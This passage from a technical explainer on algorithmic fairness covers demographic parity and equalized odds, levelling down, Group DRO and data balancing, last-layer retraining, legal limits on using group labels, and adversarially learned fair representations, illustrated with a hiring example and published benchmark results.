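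If the approval rates may differ by up to ten points, the bound falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and the minimum number of errors falls from 90 to 60. Equalized odds has no such bound, since a perfect classifier satisfies it. Errors in the parity bound are measured against the developer's labels, which may be wrong. In the firm whose recruiters mislabelled 30 qualified members of group B, parity would seem to require 120 errors, but up to 30 of those could be correct decisions.

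### Constraints that slip on new data

A classifier that satisfies its constraint on the training data may violate it on new people from the same source. Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on how much larger the violation can be on new people. For demographic parity, the extra violation for a group of $n_g$ people typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_g}$. For equalized odds, $n_g$ is replaced by the number of people in the group who share a label, so the smallest combination of group and label sets the limit.

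The 90 qualified members of group B are the smallest combination of group and qualification among the applicants. Even for a classifier fixed in advance, a true positive rate of 46.7% measured on 90 people has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for the 93.3% measured on group A's 420. Reducing the standard error for group B to one point would take about 2,500 qualified members. Training makes the estimate less reliable, because it searches through many classifiers for one that happens to meet the constraint on these particular 90 people.

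Large networks can also satisfy a fairness constraint by memorising the training labels. A network that has memorised every label has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups. It therefore satisfies equalized odds on the training data, and the constraint no longer has any influence, however large the gap on new data. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova et al., 2021) reported such overfitting in large networks tested on face recognition and medical images. In 2019, Cotter and colleagues had proposed fitting the classifier on one part of the data and updating the multipliers on another. The second part can reveal violations even when the network has memorised the first, but the developer has to divide an already small group in two.

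### Levelling down

Nothing in a constraint on a gap stops an algorithm from levelling down. Suppose the firm wants equal opportunity. Starting again from the classifier that approves only strong applications, it can raise group B's true positive rate to 93.3% or lower group A's to 46.7%:

| | Who is affected | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raise group B | Approve 210 more people, 42 of them qualified | +126 |
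| Lower group A | Reject 280 more people, 196 of them qualified | +112 |

Lowering group A causes fewer errors than raising group B, so an algorithm that minimises errors under this constraint will lower group A. But a small change in how the firm weights errors can reverse that choice. If it counted a missed qualified applicant as 1.1 errors instead of 1, the algorithm would raise group B.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down results from how the field measures fairness. If a measure captures only how performance is distributed between groups, they say, developers can correct only the distribution. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default" and point out that it conflicts with the field's presumed aim of improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups. They don't rule out levelling down in every case, but they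 find that researchers rarely do the measurement and reporting needed to justify it. They want developers to start from the harms people suffer.

The argument is strongest for diagnosis, where one patient's correct result takes nothing from another, and weaker where places are limited. In the care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, choosing patients by health instead of cost gave more places to Black patients and fewer to white patients, but the patients chosen were sicker. The argument also depends on the labels. If group A's high true positive rate partly reflects recruiters who were generous to that group, lowering it may correct a mistake. Neither point justifies what the firm does in the job example above, where the labels are correct and it simply stops hiring people who qualify.

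### Who gains and who loses

The evidence differs by type of data. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier studies of images and text. Zietlow and colleagues found that mitigation reduced image models' performance for all groups, and most for the advantaged one. Maheshwari and colleagues looked at combinations of protected attributes and found that mitigation hurt the best-off group without helping the worst-off.

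For tabular data, Chen and colleagues found something closer to a transfer from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged group. They tested eight mitigation methods on 44 tasks concerning income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's approval rate rose with a large effect size in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and its true positive rate in 21.9% to 87.5%. The advantaged group's approval rate fell with a large effect size in 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks, and its true positive rate in 25.0% to 62.5%. Methods that closed more of the gap tended to produce both larger gains and larger losses. Neither measure shows how many unqualified people a model approves, so both can rise without accuracy improving.

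The eight methods did not include the reductions method, and there are signs that it can level down on tabular data too. In Barker and colleagues' comparison on the census data, it cut the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income from 21.7 points to 6.0. They also report the ratio of the two shares, so the shares themselves can be calculated. The ordinary network predicted a high income for about 30% of men and 9% of women, and the reductions method for about 11% and 5%. The gap shrank because both groups got fewer favourable predictions, with the share for women falling by nearly half. On the reoffending data, by contrast, the same calculation shows higher rates of favourable predictions for both groups, although accuracy dropped from 66% to 56%. Boubekraoui and colleagues also suspect that their combined constraint reduces positive predictions in all groups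 when there are only two classes.

Chen and colleagues also tried applying the best existing method only to the disadvantaged group, leaving everyone else's predictions unchanged. The disadvantaged group still gained without any loss to the advantaged group, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. The total approval rate was only 0.01 higher on average. They call this a preliminary result. The approach requires knowing each person's group at the moment of decision, and it can't work where the number of places is fixed, because every extra approval displaces somebody.

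Group averages can also hide losses within a group. The master's thesis *Quantifying Fairness and Performance Trade-offs in Bias-Mitigated Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) uses a second classifier to identify the kinds of people whom mitigation leaves worse off. Every method tested harmed a non-trivial share of individuals. A developer can check for such harm by comparing the decision for each person before and after adding the constraint, to see which qualified people lost approval and which groups they belong to.

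## Training for the worst-performing group

A constraint on a fairness gap gives a developer as much credit for harming the better-served group as for helping the other. A developer can remove that incentive by minimising the loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss within group $g$. Harming a better-served group can't lower the maximum, so the objective doesn't reward levelling down, but it doesn't prevent it either. The classifier that approves only strong applications is wrong about 28% of group A and 22% of group B, and no classifier with the same inputs can do better for group A. A classifier that made 18 more mistakes in group B would have equal error rates and the same maximum of 28%.

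The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. Researchers who study shortcuts usually treat each combination of attribute and label as a group. If the applicants are divided this way, the worst-performing group is the unqualified members of group A, with 40% accuracy, followed by the qualified members of group B, with 46.7%.

### How Group DRO works

The standard algorithm for this objective is Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It gives each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1, and solves

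$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\theta).$$

This is the same problem, because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the group with the largest loss. It also explains the name, since the model is trained for the worst possible mixture of the groups.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Measure each group's loss $L_g$.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
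3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust $\theta$ slightly to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 0.8, and $\eta = 0.5$. The multipliers are $e^{0.1} = 1.105$ and $e^{0.4} = 1.492$, which change the weights to 0.553 and 0.746. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.43 and 0.57. If the losses never changed, the second group would have 95% of the weight after ten updates. In practice, step 4 lowers its loss, and another group may then have the highest loss.

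Group DRO and the reductions method use the same exponential update rule, but Group DRO updates its group weights based on group losses, while the reductions method updates its multipliers based on constraint violations. To save computation, the original version of Group DRO measures the loss of one randomly chosen group at each step, and it takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

### Why memorisation defeats it

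Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to test the method. They pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water, usually the matching habitat, so a model can use the background as a shortcut for telling waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images include 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. (Some later papers swap land and water in these counts.) They also tested the method on MultiNLI and on the hair-colour task from CelebA, in which blond men are the rarest group. In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and it can use words like "never" as a shortcut for predicting contradiction.

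The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data:

| | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, usual settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty on large parameters | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
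| MultiNLI, usual settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, Group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA and barely improved it on MultiNLI. It failed because the networks had memorised the training data, which is also why fixed example weights can fail in large networks. Every group's loss was close to zero, so every multiplier $e^{\eta L_g}$ was close to 1 and the group weights hardly changed.

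As with reweighting, a strong penalty or early stopping makes the weights matter again. Under the penalty, standard training correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's Waterbirds training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

Small groups still lost more accuracy on new data. In the smallest Waterbirds group, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. At $C = 2$, the value that worked best, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training keeps lowering the small group's loss for longer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

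Fixed weights would be simpler than weights that change at every step. If the loss is convex in $\theta$ (shaped like a single bowl), some fixed set of weights yields the same model as Group DRO, but finding that set requires solving the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sampling all groups equally often gave 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for a fully tuned Group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal sampling gave 64.8%, worse than standard training.

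### Balancing the data instead

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tuned the simple methods as carefully as Group DRO. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, running each combination five times, and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data (held-out examples for comparing candidate models). In their fourth dataset, CivilComments, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is mentions of religion, race or other identities.

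| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Sampling groups equally often | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Cutting every group to the size of the smallest | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO leads on average only because of its MultiNLI result. On the other three datasets, cutting the groups to equal size averages 82.2% and Group DRO averages 81.3%. Cutting is also much faster, at 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39, because it discards most of the data. It keeps only 224 of the Waterbirds images but still achieves the best result in that column.

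MultiNLI may differ because its shortcut helps with only a small share of the sentence pairs, so a model has to learn much more than the shortcut to do well. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing this dataset by discarding examples hurts performance more than breaking the mild correlation improves it.

Standard training reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in these experiments, compared with 60.0% under the usual settings in Sagawa's. Much of the improvement that papers credit to a method may therefore come from tuning for the worst group.

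### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a typical network computes a prediction from a weighted sum of the features in the representation $Z$. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrain only that layer. They train a network in the standard way, discard its last layer and freeze the rest. Then they sample equal numbers of held-out examples from each group and fit a new last layer to this sample by logistic regression, with a penalty that lets the layer drop irrelevant features. They do this with ten different samples and average the resulting weights.

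Fitting a new layer to held-out data raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. These results are about as good as Group DRO's on every dataset except MultiNLI, and the method needs group labels only for the held-out data. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The new layer works less well if the developer fits it to the original training data.

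For this to work, standard training must already have produced features that distinguish the birds, even though the finished model relied on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on ordinary Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal test images and 93.7% on grey ones. Another network, trained only on images of birds in their matching habitats, scored 38.4% on normal test images but 94% on grey ones, nearly matching the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. On these data, reliance on the background lowered accuracy mainly through the weights in the last layer.

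Pretraining on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, may have given the networks some of the bird features. But the researchers got similar results from small networks without pretraining, on images that joined an easy digit to a harder picture. The approach failed only in the extreme case where the digit predicted the label perfectly and the harder picture showed a car or truck. A new last layer then could not distinguish cars from trucks with high accuracy.

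### Other datasets

Waterbirds and CelebA have strong, known shortcuts, which suits these methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) covered more varied problems in *Change is Hard*. Their comparison, SubpopBench, was the largest of its time. They tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and trained more than 10,000 models.

Balancing the data used to train the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points when the main problem was a shortcut and by 11.9 points when it was a rare label. It made no difference when the main problem was a rare attribute, the case closest to an underrepresented demographic group. Balancing the data for the earlier layers raised accuracy by 1.1 points in that case, so the features from standard training are not always good enough. Neither method helped when the test data contained kinds of examples missing from training.

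The effect of Group DRO can depend heavily on the dataset. Yang and colleagues tested it without group labels on two collections of chest X-rays, using the diagnoses as groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.7% on one collection and fell from 68.6% to 67.4% on the other. They also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions of at least one label were wrong. A developer of a diagnostic model who looked only at worst-group accuracy could therefore miss a rise in false alarms.

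Newer methods have added little on the standard tests. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, penalise a last layer that relies on differences between groups with the same label. They report a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.3% for the best rival they list, and tie with the best rival on CelebA at 91.4%. Kirichenko's team reported 92.9% on Waterbirds three years earlier, although they used group-balanced held-out data for the last layer. Results for the same method also vary between papers. Park and colleagues list Group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, while Sagawa's team reported 91.4%, so a one-point lead is very weak evidence that a method is better.

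### When the worst group is simply harder to predict

A group can have the highest loss because its members are hard to predict, in which case giving it more weight won't help. With the inputs the firm has, no model can get the average loss below 0.59 in group A or 0.52 in group B. If a model has reached 0.59 in group A and 0.58 in group B, group DRO will keep moving weight to group A, where no improvement is possible, and away from group B, where the loss could still fall by 0.06.

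Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, therefore compare each group with its own lowest achievable loss $L_g^\star$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \big(L_g(\theta) - L_g^\star\big)$$

The framework is meant for hospitals where patients have had different tests, so some records contain less information than others. It estimates $L_g^\star$ by training separate models on each group and measuring their loss on held-out patients. On three medical datasets, the framework had up to 79% lower worst-group loss than existing methods. It also includes a new architecture for sharing information between groups, so the improvement isn't due to the objective alone. Patients whose tests reveal little will still get poor predictions under this objective, and a hospital might help them more by ordering better tests.

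### When the minority group changes

Group DRO prepares a model for new proportions of the groups, on the assumption that each group's members will look the same in use as in training, which is risky for a group with few examples. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, trained on CelebA pictures in which no blond man wore glasses, then tested on pictures in which every blond man did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data. Glasses may make blond men somewhat harder to classify in any case, but probably not by almost 30 points.

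In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. Surprisingly, Group DRO scored slightly higher than on the original data, 91.7% instead of 90.6%, because the original dataset mislabels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With the labels corrected, Group DRO scored 94.1% on the original test, so the change of species lowered its score by 2.4 points.

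Jo and colleagues extend Group DRO by moving each training example's representation $z$ a short distance, in whichever direction raises the loss most, before fitting it:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_q \; \sum_g q_g\; E_g\Big[\max_{\|z' - z\| \le \epsilon_g} \ell\big(h_\theta(z'),\, y\big)\Big], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the last layer and $E_g$ is the average over group $g$. Smaller groups get a larger radius $\epsilon_g$ because their few examples represent the group less reliably. On the pictures with glasses, this raised worst-group accuracy to 72.1%. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to financial data, but moves the inputs themselves.

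In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) repeated the glasses test and got almost the same figures, 59.2% for Group DRO and 72.4% for the extension. They added a test on toxic comments that mention Black people. These comments never also mentioned white people in training but always did in the test. Group DRO scored 34.8% and the extension 40.8%.

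Their own method uses validation data to learn settings such as $\epsilon_g$, and its best versions reached 82.8% on the faces and 59.5% on the comments. Most of that gain does not come from moving the representations, since the method still scored 77.0% and 57.9% with $\epsilon_g$ fixed at zero. It more likely comes from also training the network's earlier layers on the validation data, which gives the method additional examples with group labels. The improvement on the comments came with a fall in average accuracy from 87.8% to 78.5%.

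### Training without group labels

Most datasets don't record the groups that matter, so researchers have looked for ways to infer them. Just Train Twice, one of the methods in Idrissi's comparison, infers them from a network's mistakes. The developer trains a network briefly, on the theory that it will learn the shortcut before anything else. The examples it gets wrong should then be mostly ones where the shortcut fails, such as waterbirds on land. The developer adds extra copies of those examples to the data (between 4 and 100 of each in Idrissi's trials) and trains a second network.

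Other methods cluster the network's representations of the training examples. If those representations reflect the background, waterbirds on land should form their own cluster, and Group DRO can treat the clusters as groups. A developer who has group labels for a few examples can also train a second model to predict groups for the rest.

A model's errors are an unreliable guide to which examples need more weight when the labels are wrong. At the firm whose recruiters marked down 30 qualified members of group B, the model approved 3 of the 30. Those approvals were correct, but they count as mistakes against the firm's records, and adding extra copies of those 3 records to the training data would teach the next model to reject such people. Even on the standard benchmarks, Just Train Twice averaged 74.1% worst-group accuracy in Idrissi's comparison, while sampling the labels equally often, without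 trying to find groups, averaged 76.2%.

Methods that infer groups usually still need group labels for choosing settings, such as how long to train the first network and how many copies to add. Researchers generally choose the settings that give the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which they can't calculate without knowing the groups. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

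Yang and colleagues found that developers can choose a model without group data by picking the one with the highest accuracy on its worst label. On six datasets, this lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points compared with choosing by the true worst group, whereas choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0. The method probably works because the worst group often belongs to the label that the model predicts worst, as blond men do in CelebA, but developers can't count on that for every protected group.

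Recent methods still rely on labelled validation data. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers two groups during training from how clearly each example resembles others with its label. It then retrains the last layer of every saved version of the network on group-balanced validation data and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% across four benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best rival with the same access to labels.

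Shen and colleagues ran a version of the glasses test with no group labels in the training data and labels on 15% of the validation data. Standard training scored 25.0%, two existing methods that train a group predictor scored 58.6% and 66.7%, and the researchers' own method scored 76.7%. With these methods, a developer doesn't have to label the whole training set, but someone still has to label a sample.

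### Whether developers may use group labels

European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data about people, including their ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not their sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems when they strictly need such data to detect and correct bias. The provider must record why synthetic, anonymised or other data would not be enough. It must also limit access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that deploy them.

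In the United States, using group labels may itself count as discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate thresholds for groups A and B would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Group DRO and last-layer retraining are easier to defend because they use group labels only to train the model, which doesn't need them to make predictions.

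An employer could still face a claim for choosing a model because of its effect on racial groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better than minority candidates. The city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for discrimination, and it didn't have that evidence. It is less clear how that reasoning applies to a developer who changes the training objective before the model has scored any applicants.

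## Removing group information from what the model learns

The methods described so far constrain a model's errors or decisions but let it keep information about people's groups. A developer can instead try to remove that information from the representation $Z$, the internal numbers from which the model makes its prediction. If nobody could work out a person's group from $Z$, any decision based on $Z$ would be unrelated to the group. Deleting the group from the inputs doesn't achieve this because other inputs reveal it, as Kamiran and Calders found with sex in the census data. The developer therefore uses group labels during training to make $Z$ similar across groups.

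Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, proposed dividing the work between two parties. An impartial party turns people's data into a representation that hides the group, and companies then train whatever classifiers they like on it. In their version, the model learns a set of $K$ prototypes, which are points among the inputs, and assigns each person to nearby prototypes with higher probability than to distant ones. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms. One is the error in predicting the label, another is the error in reconstructing the original inputs, and the third is

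$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|M_k^a - M_k^b\big|,$$

where $M_k^g$ is the average probability with which members of group $g$ go to prototype $k$. On the census data, no prototype's share differed between women and men by more than 0.27 percentage points.

Zemel and colleagues noted that if members of one group really are more likely to succeed at university, a representation that hides group membership will distort predictions of success. They called for a more general approach that would not force equality or quotas, but later work has not removed the difficulty.

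### Training an encoder against an adversary

Comparing average assignments can miss subtler traces of the group. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the fixed comparison with a network that looks for whatever traces remain. Their method has an encoder $f$, which turns the input $X$ into $Z$, a predictor $g$, which estimates the label $Y$ from $Z$, and an adversary $h$, which estimates the group $A$ from $Z$. Leaving out an optional term for reconstructing the input, training solves

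$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\max_{h}\; E\Big[\ell\big(g(f(X)),\,Y\big) - \lambda\,\ell\big(h(f(X)),\,A\big)\Big].$$

Updates to the adversary lower its own loss, which raises the whole expression. Updates to the encoder lower the predictor's loss and raise the adversary's. Edwards and Storkey alternate between the two kinds of update.

Ordinary training software only lowers losses, but a small addition lets it handle all three networks at once. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced this addition, the gradient reversal layer, for adapting models to new kinds of data. To find out how each parameter affects a loss, the software passes slopes backwards through the network, from output to input. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. Going forwards, it passes $Z$ on unchanged, and going backwards, it multiplies the slopes by $-\lambda$. As *Domain-Adversarial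 Training of Neural Networks* (2015) sets out, the encoder's parameters $\theta_f$ then change by

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \theta_f}\right),$$

where $L_Y$ is the predictor's loss, $L_A$ the adversary's and $\eta$ the step size. Suppose that raising one parameter increases $L_Y$ with a slope of 0.2 and $L_A$ with a slope of 0.5. At $\lambda = 1$ the combined slope is −0.3, so the software raises the parameter, making the predictor slightly worse and the adversary much worse. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the combined slope is 0.15, and the software lowers it.

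Any decision rule based on $Z$ can double as an adversary, and Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, use this to connect the adversary to fairness. Score an adversary by the share of group A it identifies correctly, plus the same share for group B, minus 1. Guessing scores 0. Now take a classifier with approval rates $r_A$ and $r_B$, where $r_A$ is the higher, and guess "group A" for everyone it approves and "group B" for everyone it rejects. The score is

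$$r_A + (1 - r_B) - 1 = r_A - r_B,$$

which is the gap in approval rates. The best possible adversary scores at least as high, so its score is an upper limit on the gap for every classifier that anyone could build on $Z$. If $Z$ records only whether a job application is strong or weak, for example, an adversary that guesses "group A" for strong applications is right about 80% of each group. Its score is 0.6, and the classifier that approves strong applications has a gap of 60 points.

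Training may not find the best adversary, though. Edwards and Storkey report that the encoder gets only weak gradients from an adversary that is too good and uninformative ones from a poor adversary. They sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90%. An encoder can also defeat every adversary by giving everyone the same $Z$, but that $Z$ is useless for prediction.

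Some methods avoid this contest. Distribution matching adds a penalty for differences between the groups' representations, often the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between group averages over a chosen family of functions of $Z$. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) uses invertible networks as encoders so that one can calculate exactly how likely each $Z$ is in each group. If the groups are equally common and $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between their representations, no adversary can identify the group correctly more than $(1+\Delta)/2$ of the time. For the strong-or-weak representation, $\Delta$ is 0.6, so the limit is 80%. This limit is only as reliable as the estimate of how the inputs are distributed in each group.

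### Two kinds of independence

Most of these methods aim for marginal invariance, $Z \perp A$, which means that $Z$ has the same distribution in every group. If the decision is some function $d(Z)$ and doesn't otherwise use the group, demographic parity follows at once:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) = P(d(Z) = 1 \mid A = a) = P(d(Z) = 1 \mid A = b) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = b)$$

Class-conditional invariance, $Z \perp A \mid Y$, requires the same distribution only among people with the same label. The adversary in this case also receives $Y$, so it gets no credit for noticing that one group has a higher base rate. Repeating the argument within each label gives equalized odds:

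$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = a) = P(d(Z) = 1 \mid Y = y, A = a) = P(d(Z) = 1 \mid Y = y, A = b) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = b)$$

Two groups can have equal approval rates at one cut-off even if their representations are easy to tell apart, so equal approval rates don't show that group information has been removed from the representations.

The applicant example shows what each condition costs. Suppose the encoder sees an applicant's group and whether the application is strong or weak, and outputs a $Z$ of "high" or "low", partly at random. The firm approves everyone with a high $Z$. The table gives the version with the fewest errors under each condition:

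| | No condition | $Z \perp A$ | $Z \perp A \mid Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, A and B | 80% and 20% | 80% and 80% | 57% and 50% |
| True positive rate, A and B | 93% and 47% | 93% and 87% | 67% and 67% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 60% and 9% | 60% and 77% | 43% and 43% |
| Total errors | 262 | 370 | 380 |

In this example, class-conditional invariance narrows the gap mainly by making group A worse off. It takes approval away from 112 qualified members of group A and gives it to 18 in group B. Marginal invariance causes fewer errors and also brings the groups' error rates closer together, but only because they started so far apart. Forcing a perfect classifier to approve 60% of each group would instead move the error rates apart, raising group B's false positive rate from 0 to 43% while group A's stayed at 0.

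### What happened on real data

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They used normalising flows because the better-known methods had failed to remove the information. To make the conflict visible, they widened the difference in base rates by deleting half the positive examples from the group that had fewer. In the Dutch census data, where the task is to predict who has a high-level occupation, this left base rates of about 20% for women and 62% for men.

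Each cell below gives the result for standard training, then for $Z \perp A$, then for $Z \perp A \mid Y$, averaged over three runs:

| Task | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch occupations, by sex | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| US incomes, by sex | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| US communities' crime rates, by racial make-up | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
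| Taiwanese credit defaults, by sex | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs, by sex | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart, by sex | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

On the Dutch data, marginal invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap, but it made the equalized odds gap six times larger and the model much less accurate. The equalized odds gap under marginal invariance was still 0.27 with the original base rates of 33% and 63%, so the widened base rates are not the main reason. The parity bound described earlier makes some loss unavoidable. But when Parikh and colleagues aligned only the final scores, they got the same parity with an AUC of 0.81 instead of 0.71.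 A developer who needs only parity therefore loses more predictive performance than necessary by removing information from the whole representation.

The results were much milder on COMPAS and the X-rays, where marginal invariance reduced the equalized odds gap, probably because standard training had exaggerated the difference between the groups. The class-conditional models indicate how large a parity gap would remain under equalized odds. On the Dutch data that gap was 0.27, already close to standard training's 0.30, so removing the whole gap went far past the target. For fluid in the lungs it was 0.05, compared with 0.15 for standard training, so reducing the parity gap to 0.01 was still an improvement. Marginal removal worked better at about half the maximum strength, leaving equalized odds gaps of only 0.02 and 0.01 on the X-ray tasks with almost no loss of AUC.

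The class-conditional results look much better overall, but some of the figures are in doubt. For US incomes, the paper's individual runs have equalized odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48, which can't average to the 0.08 it reports. The individual Dutch results are slightly worse than the reported average, with gaps of 0.06 or 0.07 and AUCs of 0.86 or 0.87, but still far better than those for marginal invariance. The crime data contain too few positive examples in one group to support a conclusion. The gaps also depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, marginal invariance left an equalized odds gap of only 0.06 on US incomes, because the model predicted a high income for very few people.

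Class-conditional invariance generally conflicts with calibration by group, as equalized odds does. It can also hide real medical differences. If one group's sick patients are more severely ill because doctors diagnose them later, the encoder must still give sick patients in both groups the same distribution of representations. The same $Z$ then corresponds to a milder illness in one group than in the other.

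### When base rates change

The two conditions also behave differently when a disease becomes more common in one group. Suppose the model stays fixed and people with a given label and group look the same as before. Then $P(Z \mid Y, A)$ doesn't change, and class-conditional invariance survives. The overall distribution in group $g$, whose new base rate is $\pi_g$, is

$$P(Z \mid A = g) = \pi_g\, P(Z \mid Y = 1, A = g) + (1 - \pi_g)\, P(Z \mid Y = 0, A = g),$$

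so a change in one group's base rate generally breaks marginal invariance.

Parikh and colleagues checked this by training models on data with equal base rates and testing them on data with increasingly unequal ones. With marginal invariance, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional invariance, the equalized odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, while the parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32 as the base rates diverged. The researchers created the shift by deleting examples, which guarantees that people with the same label and group look the same in the training and test data. A real change in diagnostic criteria might also change what a typical patient looks like.

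### Information that stays behind

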